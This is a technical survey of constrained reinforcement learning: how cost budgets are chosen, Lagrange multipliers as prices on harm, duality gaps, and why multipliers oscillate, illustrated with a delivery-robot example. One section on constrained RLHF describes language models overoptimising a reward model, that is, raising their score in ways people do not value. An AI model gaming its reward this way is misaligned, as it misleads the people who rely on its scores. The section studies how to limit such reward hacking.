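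The first attempt to produce this behaviour used fixed penalties, with seven values for each penalty weight. With only the marker requirement, all seven runs met it, and many were also good at reaching the goal. With the lava requirement added, two of the 49 combinations gave a policy that met both requirements and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer grid might have found one, but this search already took 343 training runs, even though the three requirements can be stated in one sentence.

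Frequencies that are reasonable individually can be unworkable together. When Roy and colleagues imposed five requirements at once, the multiplier method found policies that met all of them but did not learn to reach the goal. The agent had settled into a trivial behaviour that it could not leave without temporarily breaking a constraint. They added a further constraint, that the agent reach its goal in 99 per cent of episodes, and let the multiplier on that constraint also raise the weight on reward. The agent then passed through policies that broke the other limits before finding one that met them all and did the task. With this remedy, the designer must also choose a frequency for success.

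An impossible frequency can do more damage. In another test, the agent was required never to touch the ground, which it could not do. The multiplier grew without bound, the learned value estimates diverged, and performance collapsed. Scaling the weights on reward and the constraints so that they always add up to 1 prevented the collapse, and the agent could recover once the researchers replaced the impossible limit with a feasible one. This scaling keeps training stable, but someone still has to notice that the limit is impossible and change it.

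Restated in this form, the default of 25 permits unsafe behaviour on 2.5 per cent of steps, which is easier to judge and to object to than a total of 25. Whether a warehouse robot may spend 2.5 per cent of its working time in contact with things it ought to avoid probably depends on whether those things are shelves or colleagues. Knowing the frequency does not settle what limit is acceptable, however. A game designer who asks for 90 per cent attention to a marker has the authority to decide what looks right on screen. For harm to other people, the number needs some justification beyond the designer's judgement, and Roy and colleagues do not claim to supply one. Tomilin and colleagues cite their argument in 2026 as a reason to specify behaviour through constraints, but still use the default of 25 rather than their method of setting limits.

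### Limits from engineering and law

Technical standards and laws contain limits that people have already debated, but most of these limits define a violation without specifying how often one may occur. From a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour, a designer knows when to record a cost, but not how many steps per trip a car may spend above the limit. Read literally, the limit allows none. In one of Ji and colleagues' tasks, a robot hand throws a ball to another hand and incurs a cost whenever a joint in its forefinger turns more than 10 degrees either way, which is half of the joint's range. A manufacturer's data sheet could supply such an angle for a real hand, but not the budget d.

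The European standard EN 50160 specifies both the permitted voltage range on public electricity networks and how often the voltage may leave it. Under the 2010 edition, in normal operation, 95 per cent of the ten-minute average voltages at a low-voltage connection must lie within 10 per cent of the nominal value in every week. On a 230-volt supply, that means between 207 and 253 volts. A week contains 1,008 ten-minute intervals, so about 50 may fall outside this range. A designer who trains a voltage controller on one-week episodes, with a cost of 1 for each interval outside the range, can therefore set the budget at d = 50 and cite the standard.

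Even here the budget is looser than the standard, because it limits only the average while the standard applies to every week. A controller could therefore fail the standard in one week and make up for it in the next three. The standard also requires every ten-minute average to stay between 15 per cent below the nominal value and 10 per cent above it. This is a second constraint, with a budget of zero and the difficulties that a zero budget brings. Finally, each customer's connection has its own voltage, so a single cost summed over a whole street would let good supply at most houses make up for bad supply at one.

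To use a limit of this kind, a designer needs a standard that covers the harm in question and has to check which statistic it limits. The standard's drafters had existing networks and equipment in mind, so the limit may not suit a new system. For example, a learned controller might run at the edge of the band for 50 intervals every week because doing so increases its reward, and it would still comply with a rule written for occasional lapses.

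### The point where a score stops tracking quality

In language-model training, a reward can need a limit. Developers commonly train a language model against a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. Because the prediction is imperfect, a language model that raises its score far enough starts to do so in ways that people do not value. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) sets its thresholds at the point where this begins.

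"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" combines two scores for dialogue quality and compares them with a separate evaluation. As training raised the scores, the evaluation improved at first and then got worse. The paper uses the turning points as thresholds in a constrained problem, where Lagrange multipliers weight the scores to keep each one within the range where it is still a useful guide. Of these approaches, this one is the closest to the saturation point of Ray and colleagues, because it sets the thresholds by measuring where raising the scores further stops helping.

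The turning points depend on which scores are in use, and Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between the scores strongly affects where the turning points lie. For example, suppose two scores measure much the same thing, and quality improves until their sum reaches 8 and then declines. A designer who tests each score with the other held at zero finds a turning point of 8 both times. Setting both thresholds to 8 would then allow a sum of 16, twice the level at which quality starts to fall. The designer therefore has to measure the turning points while both scores vary.

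The method also needs a measure of quality that is better than the scores and that the policy has not yet learned to exploit. If that measure were reliable and easy to obtain, developers could train on it directly. Moskovitz and colleagues also propose a search that finds the thresholds within a single training run, which avoids the earlier runs but uses the evaluation repeatedly. The evaluation then influences training, though only through the thresholds, so it is a less independent check on the result. The method has a more basic problem with harms to people, because many of them, such as injuries, have no point at which further reduction stops being an improvement.

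### A threshold on a learned safety score

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses a cost that has no natural unit. People compared pairs of answers for harmfulness and also labelled each answer as safe or harmful. A cost model trained only on the comparisons could rank answers, but its scores would have no meaningful zero. The labels supply one through a second term in the training loss, which pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Zero therefore marks the labellers' boundary between safe and harmful, as far as the model has learned it.

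The constraint then adds a tunable offset to the average cost and compares the result with zero, which lets developers set a budget below zero. The second training term has the same form as a standard classifier, in which a score c corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ) that an answer is harmful. If these probabilities were accurate, an answer scoring 0 would have a 50 per cent chance of being harmful, and one scoring −3 would have a chance of about 5 per cent. Even then, a budget of −3 would not limit harmful answers to 5 per cent, because very safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average.

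Tuning the offset requires labelled answers, a trained cost model and an independent check on how many harmful answers remain. The tuned value applies only to that cost model, because retraining may stretch the scale and make −3 stricter or looser than before. Zero is the only value that keeps its meaning, and only if the labellers apply the same standard. RePO (2024) and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) changed how the scores are combined but kept zero as the boundary between safe and harmful.

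### Letting training relax the budget at a price

All of these approaches fix d before training, when the designer does not yet know what return it will allow. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, let training loosen the constraint and charge for it. The designer gives an initial budget d and a function h(u), the price of raising the budget by u, which climbs more steeply as u grows. The problem becomes

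maximise R(π) − h(u) over π and u, subject to C(π) ≤ d + u.

Training raises u as long as one more unit of budget would add more to the return than to h. The multiplier λ measures how much return another unit would add, so u stops rising where λ equals the slope of h. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) extended the idea to CMDPs.

With a budget of 4 + u, the delivery robot drives at speed 4 + u, and the multiplier that produces this speed is 10 − (4 + u) = 6 − u. If the designer sets the penalty for relaxing the budget at h(u) = u², its slope is 2u, which equals the multiplier at u = 2. The budget then rises from 4 contacts to 6 and the return from 32 to 42, with a penalty of 4. A penalty five times as large, h(u) = 5u², would limit the increase in the budget to about 0.55 contacts.

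This is useful when several requirements conflict and nobody can tell beforehand which of them are too strict. A requirement that blocks much return is relaxed more than one that blocks little, so the final values of u show the designer which of the original limits reduced return the most. This information might have helped with Roy and colleagues' agent, which had five requirements.

But the designer now has to choose h, a penalty on harm measured in units of return, and a budget was supposed to make such a penalty unnecessary. If every reward in the delivery task doubles, the multiplier at a budget of 4 + u becomes 12 − 2u. With the same penalty u², training stops at u = 3 and the robot averages 7 contacts instead of 6. A fixed budget of 4 would have stayed at 4. The budget also relaxes most where harm adds the most return. This suits a limit that someone guessed and can revise, but it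 suits a legal limit badly, because the law does not become less strict when breaking it brings more return.

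## The multiplier as the price a budget puts on harm

Resilient training raises the budget until λ equals the slope of the relaxation penalty. This works because the optimal multiplier, λ*, is the extra return from allowing one more unit of harm.

### The slope of the return–cost frontier

Let R*(d) be the highest return that any policy can earn with an expected cost of at most d. Its graph is the return–cost frontier, which never falls as d grows because a looser budget excludes fewer policies.

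At the optimal multiplier λ*, the largest value of L(π, λ*) over all policies equals R*(d). Now take any other budget d′, and let π′ be the best policy within it. The Lagrangian at π′ cannot exceed the maximum, so

R*(d) ≥ R(π′) − λ*(C(π′) − d) ≥ R*(d′) − λ*(d′ − d).

The second step uses the facts that π′ earns R*(d′) and costs at most d′. Rearranging gives

R*(d′) ≤ R*(d) + λ*(d′ − d).

The right-hand side is a straight line in d′ with slope λ*. The frontier meets this line at d and never rises above it, so if the frontier is smooth at d, its slope there is also λ*. Boyd and Vandenberghe give this argument for constrained optimisation in general in *Convex Optimization*, and *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) similarly bounds the effect of changing the budget in a CMDP. λ* is usually called a shadow price. In an example from *Optimization, Optimal Control,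 and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), the multiplier on a power limit estimates the saving from one more kilowatt.

For the delivery robot, the frontier is 10d − 0.5d² up to d = 10, and its slope is 10 − d.

| Budget | Return | Price, λ* | Best speed under a fixed penalty of λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 32 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 48 | 2 | 8 |

The last column comes from the formula x = 10 − λ. A designer who knows the frontier can therefore get the same speed from a budget of 4 or a fixed penalty of 6.

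The multiplier, or price, of a contact ranges from 2 to 8 across the rows, although a contact is the same event in each. It measures the return the designer gives up to prevent one more contact, which can differ from the damage the contact does. If each contact does damage worth 8 units of return, a budget of 4 is too loose, because the last contact adds only 6 units. At a budget of 2, the last contact adds 8 units, which equals the damage. The multiplier can also change while the damage per contact stays the same. For example, if more valuable parcels raise the return to 20x − 0.5x², the multiplier at a budget of 4 rises from 6 to 16.

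The multiplier is a slope, so it predicts only small changes well. Raising the budget from 4 to 4.1 adds 0.595 to the return, close to the predicted 0.6, but raising it from 4 to 8 adds 16, well short of the predicted 24. The inequality above shows that loosening the budget never raises the return by more than the multiplier predicts, and tightening it never lowers the return by less. For example, cutting the budget from 8 to 4 lowers the return by 16, twice what the multiplier of 2 predicts. Boyd and Vandenberghe conclude that a small multiplier rules out a large gain from loosening, and a large one means that tightening will greatly reduce the return. Tightening can still cause a large loss when the multiplier is small.

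The price is ambiguous where the frontier has a corner. Suppose the robot has only three speeds, 0, 4 and 10, with returns of 0, 32 and 50, and can draw one of them at random before each episode. Its frontier consists of two straight pieces, with slopes of 8 and 3, that meet at a budget of 4. At that budget, tightening loses 8 in return per contact, loosening gains only 3, and any λ between 3 and 8 is an optimal multiplier. If training settled at λ = 7, a designer who read it as a price would expect more than twice the true gain from a looser budget. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) shows that in convex problems with corners each multiplier is an upper bound on the gain from loosening, and recommends taking the smallest one. CMDPs with finitely many states and actions have frontiers made of straight pieces, so corners are common in them.

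### When the budget does not bind

If the best policy leaves part of the budget unused, the price is zero. This rule is called complementary slackness, and in symbols it is

λ*(C(π*) − d) = 0,

where π* is the best policy within budget. The proof is short. The Lagrangian at π* equals R(π*) + λ*(d − C(π*)), and it can't exceed its own maximum, which is R(π*). Neither λ* nor the unused budget is negative, so their product must be zero.

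With a budget of 12 contacts, the delivery robot still drives at speed 10 and leaves two contacts unused. Raising the budget to 13 would not increase its return, so the price is zero. With a budget of 8, the price is positive, so the optimal robot makes all eight contacts. When a budget binds, successful training therefore produces as much harm as the budget allows.

Whether a budget binds depends on the policy that would earn the most without it. *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023) instead tests the policy that always takes the costliest action. It correctly concludes that λ* is zero if even that policy stays within budget. It also concludes that λ* must be positive if that policy exceeds the budget and some other policy is strictly within it. The second conclusion is plausible for marketing, where larger incentives usually bring in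 more customers, but it is not true in general. A delivery robot with a top speed of 20 could make 20 contacts, over a budget of 12, but it would earn nothing at that speed. Its best speed is still 10, so the price is still zero.

### Why the duality gap is zero

The derivation of the price assumed that some λ gives the penalised problem the same optimal value as the constrained one, but such a λ may not exist. Suppose the robot with three speeds can't randomise between them and has a budget of 7. Its best permitted speed is 4, with a return of 32. The maximum of the Lagrangian is lowest at λ = 3, where speeds 4 and 10 both give 41. The difference between 41 and 32 is called the duality gap. Here λ = 3 is no longer a price, because raising the budget from 7 to 8 would not increase the best return.

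The robot can close the gap by choosing its speed at random for each episode. If it drives at speed 4 in half of its episodes and at speed 10 in the other half, it averages 7 contacts and a return of 41.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for CMDPs in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded, some policy is strictly within budget, and the policy can be any rule that assigns action probabilities to states.

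The result is surprising because the standard theorems about zero duality gaps require convexity, and the problem is not convex in the policy. Averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not average their returns. Suppose a robot can reach a customer by a north street, where it must turn right at the end, or by a south street, where it must turn left. One policy goes north and would turn right on either street. The other goes south and would turn left on either street. Both deliver every parcel, but a policy that averages their action probabilities in every state picks a street at random and then turns at random, so it delivers only half of them.

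The proof avoids this difficulty by using a policy's occupancy measure, ρ(s, a), which is the discounted share of time the policy spends in state s taking action a. The expected return is the sum of r(s, a)ρ(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and the expected cost has the same form. Both are linear in ρ, and the average of two achievable occupancy measures is also achievable. In the example, averaging the two measures leaves only right turns in the north street and only left turns in the south street. The policy with this average measure picks a street at random, then turns correctly and delivers every parcel.

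Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two budgets, d₁ and d₂, gives a policy that meets the average budget and earns the average return. The frontier at the average budget is therefore at least as high as the midpoint of the straight line between its points at d₁ and d₂. The same holds for any other weighting, so the frontier is concave, and some line touches it from above at d. If some policy is strictly within budget, that line is not vertical, and its slope is λ*.

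A neural network can represent only some policies, so Paternain and colleagues prove a second theorem for networks that can approximate every policy. Suppose that for any policy, the network can match its action probabilities in each state to within a total difference of ε. The penalised problem's optimal value then falls short of the true constrained optimum by at most

(B_R + λ_ε B_C) ε/(1 − γ),

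where B_R and B_C are the largest reward and cost in a single step, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001, λ_ε = 6 and both bounds equal to 1, the shortfall is at most 0.7, on a scale where the return can reach 100. The bound increases with the multiplier, so approximation errors can matter more when the budget is expensive to meet.

An agent that has to cross a river on a grid illustrates both theorems. A short route uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99 per cent probability, and a longer route uses a safe one. When an exact planner found the best route for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per round, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to use the safe bridge. Grouping neighbouring squares, so that the agent had to act the same way in every square of a group,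 widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

The theorems leave several difficulties unsolved. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most policy networks output only the mean of the action distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they can't approximate every policy. Such a network couldn't steer left of an obstacle half the time and right the other half without sometimes steering straight at it. Computing the best policy for a given λ may also be intractable. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that even with a zero gap, knowing λ* is not always enough to recover the right policy.

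### Uncertainty about the environment

The occupancy argument assumes fixed transition probabilities, which govern how actions change the state. Robust methods instead consider a range of probabilities and require the policy to meet its constraint in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the duality gap can then be nonzero.

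Their counterexample has two states. The agent earns 1 for each step in the first state but must also visit the second state often enough to meet a requirement. One action keeps it in the first state. The other moves it to the second with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the agent goes back to the first on the next step. A probability of 0.75 is worst for the return, because the agent leaves the first state more often, while 0.25 is worst for the visits. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a requirement of 0.1 discounted visits, their formulas give a constrained optimum of about 1.727 and a penalised optimum of 1.755.

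The gap appears because the memoryless policy that reproduces an average of two others depends on the transition probabilities, so a policy that matches the average at 0.25 will not match it at 0.75. If the agent could toss a weighted coin before each episode to choose one action for the whole episode, it would meet the requirement and earn 1.755. The gap therefore depends on which policies are allowed, and Ma and colleagues note that earlier work proved a zero gap for a different class of policies.

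The gap in this example is under 2 per cent of the return, so the example shows that the price interpretation can fail, but not how badly it fails in practice. Ma and colleagues also point out that a primal-dual method can still converge when there is a gap. Their algorithm uses no multipliers. It improves whichever constraint is violated, and improves the return only when all constraints hold within a tolerance.

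### Prices depend on units

The multiplier is measured in return per unit of cost, so its value changes when either unit does. In the delivery task with a budget of 4, doubling every reward raises λ* from 6 to 12. With the original rewards, if a second sensor records every contact again, the same limit becomes a budget of 8 recorded contacts, and λ* falls from 6 to 3. The robot drives at speed 4 in every case. A multiplier of 12 in one paper and 3 in another therefore does not show that the first system does more to avoid harm.

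The same caution applies when one system has several costs. *CLAUSE* (2025), a method for reasoning over knowledge graphs, has separate budgets for graph edges, interaction steps and tokens. It interprets each multiplier as the accuracy gained from one more edge, step or token. A step may use hundreds of tokens, so a larger multiplier for steps than for tokens is little evidence of which budget is tighter. Fixed penalties have the same problem. In the 49-run search by Roy and colleagues, the two pairs of penalties that worked had ratios of 20 to 1 and 4 to 1, so knowing that both requirements mattered would not have been enough to find either pair.

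Multiplying λ* by the budget and dividing by the return removes its units. For the delivery robot at a budget of 4, this gives 6 × 4/32 = 0.75, so loosening the budget by 1 per cent would raise the return by about 0.75 per cent. Doubling the rewards or counting each contact twice leaves this figure unchanged. But it only makes sense if the return has a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to every episode's return would change the figure without changing the best policy.

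Some algorithms, including the one Roy and colleagues use, store the multiplier as weights on cost and reward that add up to 1. A multiplier of 6 becomes a weight of 6/7 on cost and 1/7 on reward, and dividing the cost weight by the reward weight recovers the multiplier.

### Budgets that no policy can meet

If no policy can meet the budget, the multiplier λ rises without limit. Suppose the delivery robot works in a warehouse so crowded that people bump into it once per episode even when it is parked, so its expected cost is 1 + x. With a budget of 0.5, the cost exceeds the budget by at least 0.5 in every round, and at a step size of 0.5, λ rises by at least 0.25 each time. Once λ reaches 10, the robot's best choice is to stay parked, and raising λ further can't reduce the contacts. λ keeps rising anyway, and after 1,000 rounds it is at least 250, a value that mostly reflects how long training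 has run.

The same growth caused the collapse in Roy and colleagues' test of an impossible limit by making policy updates ever larger. Methods that rescale the gradient reduce this damage.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* uses the growth of λ to identify states from which no policy can satisfy the constraint. At each state, it interprets a multiplier of zero as a constraint met with room to spare, a finite positive value as one that the policy only just meets, and an infinite value as one that no policy can meet. Computed multipliers are always finite, so the method relies on a heuristic threshold. Any such threshold depends on the units of reward and cost, and the multiplier could exceed it when the constraint can be met but only with a large loss of reward.

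A rough ceiling on the true price can help to separate the two cases. If some known policy earns R₀ at a cost C₀ below the budget, the Lagrangian gives

λ* ≤ (R*(d) − R₀)/(d − C₀).

In the original delivery task with a budget of 4, the parked robot has zero return and zero cost, so λ* is at most 32/4 = 8. It is actually 6. If the multiplier stays well above 8, something other than the value of the contacts must be keeping it there. In a real task R*(d) is unknown, but replacing it with the unconstrained optimum, or any other upper bound on the return, gives a looser bound on λ*. In the crowded warehouse even the parked robot is over budget, so there is no upper bound.

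### The multiplier during training

During training, λ is the internal state of a controller and not yet a price, even if the policy can meet the budget. Its value depends on how training has gone so far. If it starts at zero and never returns to zero, it equals the step size times the sum of all past violations.

In the idealised loop, where the robot finds its best speed for each λ, the current multiplier is the correct price for some budget, even if not for the one that was set. At λ = 3, for example, the robot drives at speed 7, and 3 is the correct price for a budget of 7. This no longer holds when the policy learns gradually. Suppose the robot moves only a tenth of the way to its best speed in each round. With the same step size of 0.5 and budget of 4, three updates raise λ to 8.4 while the robot is still driving at speed 8.4. This multiplier is too high both for the current speed,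 where one more contact would add only about 1.6 to the return, and for the budget of 4, where the correct price is 6.

*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) describes the same effect when the constraint is a minimum level of performance. An untrained agent can't reach that level, so λ rises while the agent learns the task, and its size depends on how quickly the agent meets the constraint. A slow learner can therefore end up with a much larger multiplier than a fast one on the same task with the same budget.

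Interpreting λ as a price is reasonable once λ has settled, the cost is close to the budget, and the policy is nearly the best one for that λ. The last condition is the hardest to check, because a policy stuck at a poor return can also have a steady multiplier. One test is to retrain with a slightly different budget. For the delivery robot, raising the budget from 4 to 4.5 adds 2.875 to the return, or 5.75 per contact, which is close to the price of 6. With a neural-network policy, random variation between runs can easily exceed a difference of that size, so the test may need several runs at each budget.

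## Why the multiplier oscillates and the cost overshoots

The multiplier λ rises whenever the cost is above the budget, even if the cost is already falling. If the policy learns gradually, λ may be too high by the time the cost reaches the budget, so the cost keeps falling. λ then falls until the cost has climbed back to the budget, and the cycle repeats. This can happen even when every measurement is exact.

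### A mass on a spring

Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1988), analysed this cycle for neural networks of their day, long before anyone used multipliers in deep reinforcement learning. Their problem is to minimise a function f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. In the notation of constrained reinforcement learning, x stands for the policy's parameters, f for minus the return, and g for the cost minus the budget. Both x and λ change continuously:

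x′ = −∇f(x) − λ∇g(x)

λ′ = g(x)

A prime denotes a rate of change over time, and ∇ denotes a gradient. The first equation moves the policy downhill on the penalised objective, and the second is the multiplier update without its floor at zero. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second into it gives

x″ + Ax′ + g(x)∇g(x) = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

A mass on a spring moving through a thick liquid obeys an equation of the same form. The last term is the spring, which pulls x towards the constraint with a force that grows with distance. The middle term is friction, whose strength depends on A, the curvature of the penalised objective. The first term is inertia. A policy that follows its gradient has no momentum, so the inertia comes from λ, which accumulates past violations and keeps pushing the policy after they end.

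Platt and Barr prove convergence by treating ½|x′|² + ½g(x)² as the energy of the system, which falls at the rate x′ᵀAx′. If A is positive definite (the penalised objective curves upward in every direction) and x and λ stay bounded, friction removes the energy and x settles on the constraint. The method always converges when f is quadratic and the constraint is linear.

Without curvature there is no friction. Platt and Barr tested the plain method on recovering a codeword from a noisy signal. The objective was linear, and the method oscillated without settling until they added a quadratic penalty. The delivery robot would do the same if its return were 10x. The curvature of the cost also matters. A cost that rises ever more steeply adds friction as λ grows, while one that levels off reduces it. For a neural-network policy, nothing guarantees that the return and the cost have the right curvature,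 so the proof does not apply.

The oscillation also occurs in hardware. *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization* (1989) describes a circuit that solves constrained problems with voltages. Increasing the constraint forces made the voltages oscillate around the constraint before they settled.

### The delivery robot's overshoot

Let a be the learning rate of the robot's policy and b that of the multiplier. With a budget of 4 contacts, the equations are

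x′ = a(10 − x − λ)

λ′ = b(x − 4), with λ never below zero.

With a = 0.1, each round moves the robot about a tenth of the way towards its best speed for the current λ. Once λ is above zero, the excess y = x − 4 satisfies

y″ + ay′ + aby = 0.

The friction is a and the stiffness of the spring is ab. Engineers summarise such a system by its damping ratio, which is the friction divided by twice the square root of the stiffness. Here it equals

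a/(2√(ab)) = ½√(a/b).

A system oscillates if and only if its damping ratio is below 1. If both rates are 0.1, the ratio is 0.5. If the speed and the multiplier both start at zero, the continuous-time solution, with time measured in rounds, is as follows.

| Moment | Round | Contacts per episode | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost first reaches the budget | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Cost peaks | 17 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Cost returns to the budget and λ peaks | 41 | 4 | 7.0 |
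| Cost reaches its lowest point | 53 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Cost reaches the budget again | 78 | 4 | 5.8 |

For the first five rounds the robot is within budget, so the floor holds λ at zero and the robot accelerates as if there were no constraint. When it passes a speed of 4, it is still accelerating and λ has only begun to rise. The cost peaks at 7.3, almost twice the budget. λ passes its correct value of 6 while the cost is still over budget, so it keeps rising and peaks at 7.0. The cost reaches only about 4.1 contacts in the next overshoot, and after that the swings are negligible.

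Simulating the loop step by step, with λ updated before the speed in each round, gives nearly the same figures. The cost peaks at 7.32 in round 17, λ peaks at 6.92 in round 41, and the cost falls to a low of 3.49 in round 52. Thirty-six policies in a row exceed the budget.

λ peaks later than the cost because its rate of change, rather than its level, follows the violation. Without friction, the delay would be exactly a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues found this 90-degree shift between cost and multiplier in a Safety Gym run, and describe it as typical of a badly tuned integral controller, one whose output depends only on accumulated error. Friction lengthens the delay. For the delivery robot it is 24 rounds in a cycle of 73, or a third.

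Starting with the right multiplier does not prevent the overshoot either. If λ starts at 6 and the robot starts at rest, λ falls to 3.8 while the robot is still within budget, and the cost then peaks at 5.2. Stooke and colleagues make the same point about deep reinforcement learning, where each update improves the policy only partly, so λ can drift away from its initial value even if that value happens to be right.

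### Faster and slower multipliers

The next table keeps the policy rate at 0.1 and changes only the multiplier rate.

| Multiplier rate, b | Damping ratio | Peak contacts | Rounds per cycle | Swings larger than 0.1 contacts | Rounds until the cost stays within 0.1 of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.58 | 9.0 | No cycle | 1 | 391 |
| 0.025 | 1.00 | 8.4 | No cycle | 1 | 139 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 7.3 | 73 | 2 | 73 |
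| 0.4 | 0.25 | 6.1 | 32 | 4 | 66 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 5.5 | 20 | 6 | 62 |

The simulated loop gives peaks within 0.05 of these. A faster multiplier lowers the peak and shortens the cycle, as Stooke and colleagues also found in Safety Gym, but the cost crosses the budget more times before it settles. The slowest multiplier never oscillates, but it produces the highest peak and by far the longest violation. Slowing the multiplier to stop the oscillation therefore makes the overshoot worse.

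In the continuous version of the delivery example, strengthening the constraint makes the oscillation faster but does not slow convergence, whereas Platt and Barr state that it does both. Once the damping ratio is below 1, the swings shrink at a rate of a/2 whatever the value of b, so the last three rows settle at about the same time. In a loop with discrete steps, convergence can slow as well. If both updates use the values from the start of the round, the swings shrink more slowly as b grows and do not shrink at all at b = 1.

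### Slow multipliers and convergence proofs

Proofs that the multiplier method converges often assume that the multiplier changes slowly. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) gives such a proof for RCPO, an algorithm whose three parts learn at different speeds. The critic, a network that estimates future reward after subtracting λ times the cost, learns fastest, followed by the policy and then the multiplier. The critic uses discounted costs, but the λ update uses the original constraint, which can be an average over the episode or a probability of failure.

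The proof requires both step sizes to shrink over time, with the multiplier's shrinking fast enough that its ratio to the policy's tends to zero. Steps of 1/k⁰·⁶ for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier in round k would satisfy this condition. By round 100,000, the multiplier's step would be a hundredth of the policy's.

This technique, called timescale separation, removes the inertia. λ changes slowly enough for the policy to converge at each value, so the cost depends only on the current λ. For the delivery robot, x is always 10 − λ, so λ′ = b(6 − λ) and λ approaches 6 without passing it. Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges with probability one to a policy that meets the constraint, as long as every local minimum of the discounted cost also meets it. That policy may not be the best one that meets the constraint, and the theorem does not bound violations before convergence.

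Stooke and colleagues object that proofs of this kind imply many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect. If the delivery robot's λ starts at zero, it can reach 6 only by accumulating violations. The excess contacts per episode, summed over all rounds, must total at least 6/b, where b is the multiplier rate. That total is 60 at a rate of 0.1 and 600 at 0.01, regardless of how the policy learns.

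Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots whose average motor torque had to stay below 25 per cent, a limit meant to prolong the life of the motors. They compared it with PPO under fixed penalties, including zero.

| Robot | Torque, no penalty | Reward, no penalty | Torque, RCPO | Reward, RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 94 | 24.0% | 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6% | 3,364 | 25.2% | 592 |
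| Hopper | 31.5% | 2,611 | 26.0% | 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% | 617 | 24.3% | 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% | 2,990 | 26.7% | 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7% | 1,313 | 15.2% | 1,032 |

RCPO ended slightly over the limit on three robots, and Tessler and colleagues count these results as feasible or nearly so. On Ant, its cost was about two-fifths below the limit. Its worst result was on Walker2d, because the policy trained without a penalty was already within the limit and got more than five times the reward.

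These runs are weak evidence for the theorem. The multiplier's learning rate was 600 times smaller than the policy's, though this ratio is only a rough guide because the two rates have different units. Tessler and colleagues also reduced the multiplier's rate during training to avoid oscillations, but they only multiplied it by 1 − 10⁻⁹ each time. Even if they had done this at all million steps, the rate would have fallen by 0.1 per cent. Any stability the multiplier had therefore came from a small, almost constant rate, not from the vanishing ratio that the proof requires.

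### What deep learning adds

The delivery robot example assumes an exactly known cost and a well-behaved return. In deep reinforcement learning, algorithms estimate the cost from a sample of episodes, and sampling noise keeps disturbing the multiplier after the first oscillation has died away. Suppose the robot's contacts occur independently, so that an average of 4 per episode comes with a standard deviation of 2. With one episode per round and both rates at 0.1, the expected cost keeps varying around the budget with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Averaging 20 episodes per round reduces this to 0.1. Quadrupling the multiplier rate doubles the standard deviation, so a faster multiplier lowers the first peak but makes the cost noisier afterwards.

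Cost estimates are also out of date. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars with PPO-Lagrangian and updated λ once every 20,000 steps, using the average over completed episodes. Such an update cannot respond to an individual near miss. Simsir and colleagues average the cost over a recent window of episodes, which reduces noise but includes data from older policies. In the delivery simulation, using the previous round's λ in the policy step raises the peak from 7.32 to 7.49. If the cost measurement is 12 rounds old, each swing is larger than the last until the floor at zero limits them. An average over the past 25 rounds also has a mean age of 12 rounds, but it does less damage than a pure delay because averaging shrinks the measured swings.

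The optimiser can also change the update. Tetteh and Fleming adjusted λ with Adam, a common optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. The first Adam step on λ equals the learning rate times the sign of the violation, so an excess of 1 and an excess of 100 raise λ by the same amount. Later steps depend on the violation relative to earlier ones. In the extreme case where λ always moves by 0.1 and only the sign of the violation matters, the delivery robot's cost peaks at about 8.1 and stays over budget for about 70 rounds, instead of 36. Adam also averages recent gradients, so λ can keep rising after the cost has dropped below the budget. One advantage of Adam is that changing the units of cost hardly affects its steps.

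Tetteh and Fleming added a warning signal to the violation, an image model's score of how much the scene resembled an imminent crash. Across 8,572 logged updates, the signal never contributed more than 0.005, while the median gap between cost and budget was 15.2. Replaying the updates without the signal changed λ by at most 0.00036 in any run. Because the signal was so small, the logs provide little evidence of how Adam would handle a larger one.

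Accumulated violation can also take a long time to undo, a problem control engineers call windup. The cost can exceed the budget by a lot but fall below it by at most d, because costs are not negative. In Safety Gym, with episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, the largest possible excess is 975 and the largest possible slack is 25. Under the plain update, one round at the maximum cost therefore takes 39 rounds at zero cost to undo. If the delivery robot's multiplier has reached 20, the robot stays parked for 25 rounds while λ falls by 0.4 per round to 10, when driving becomes worthwhile again.

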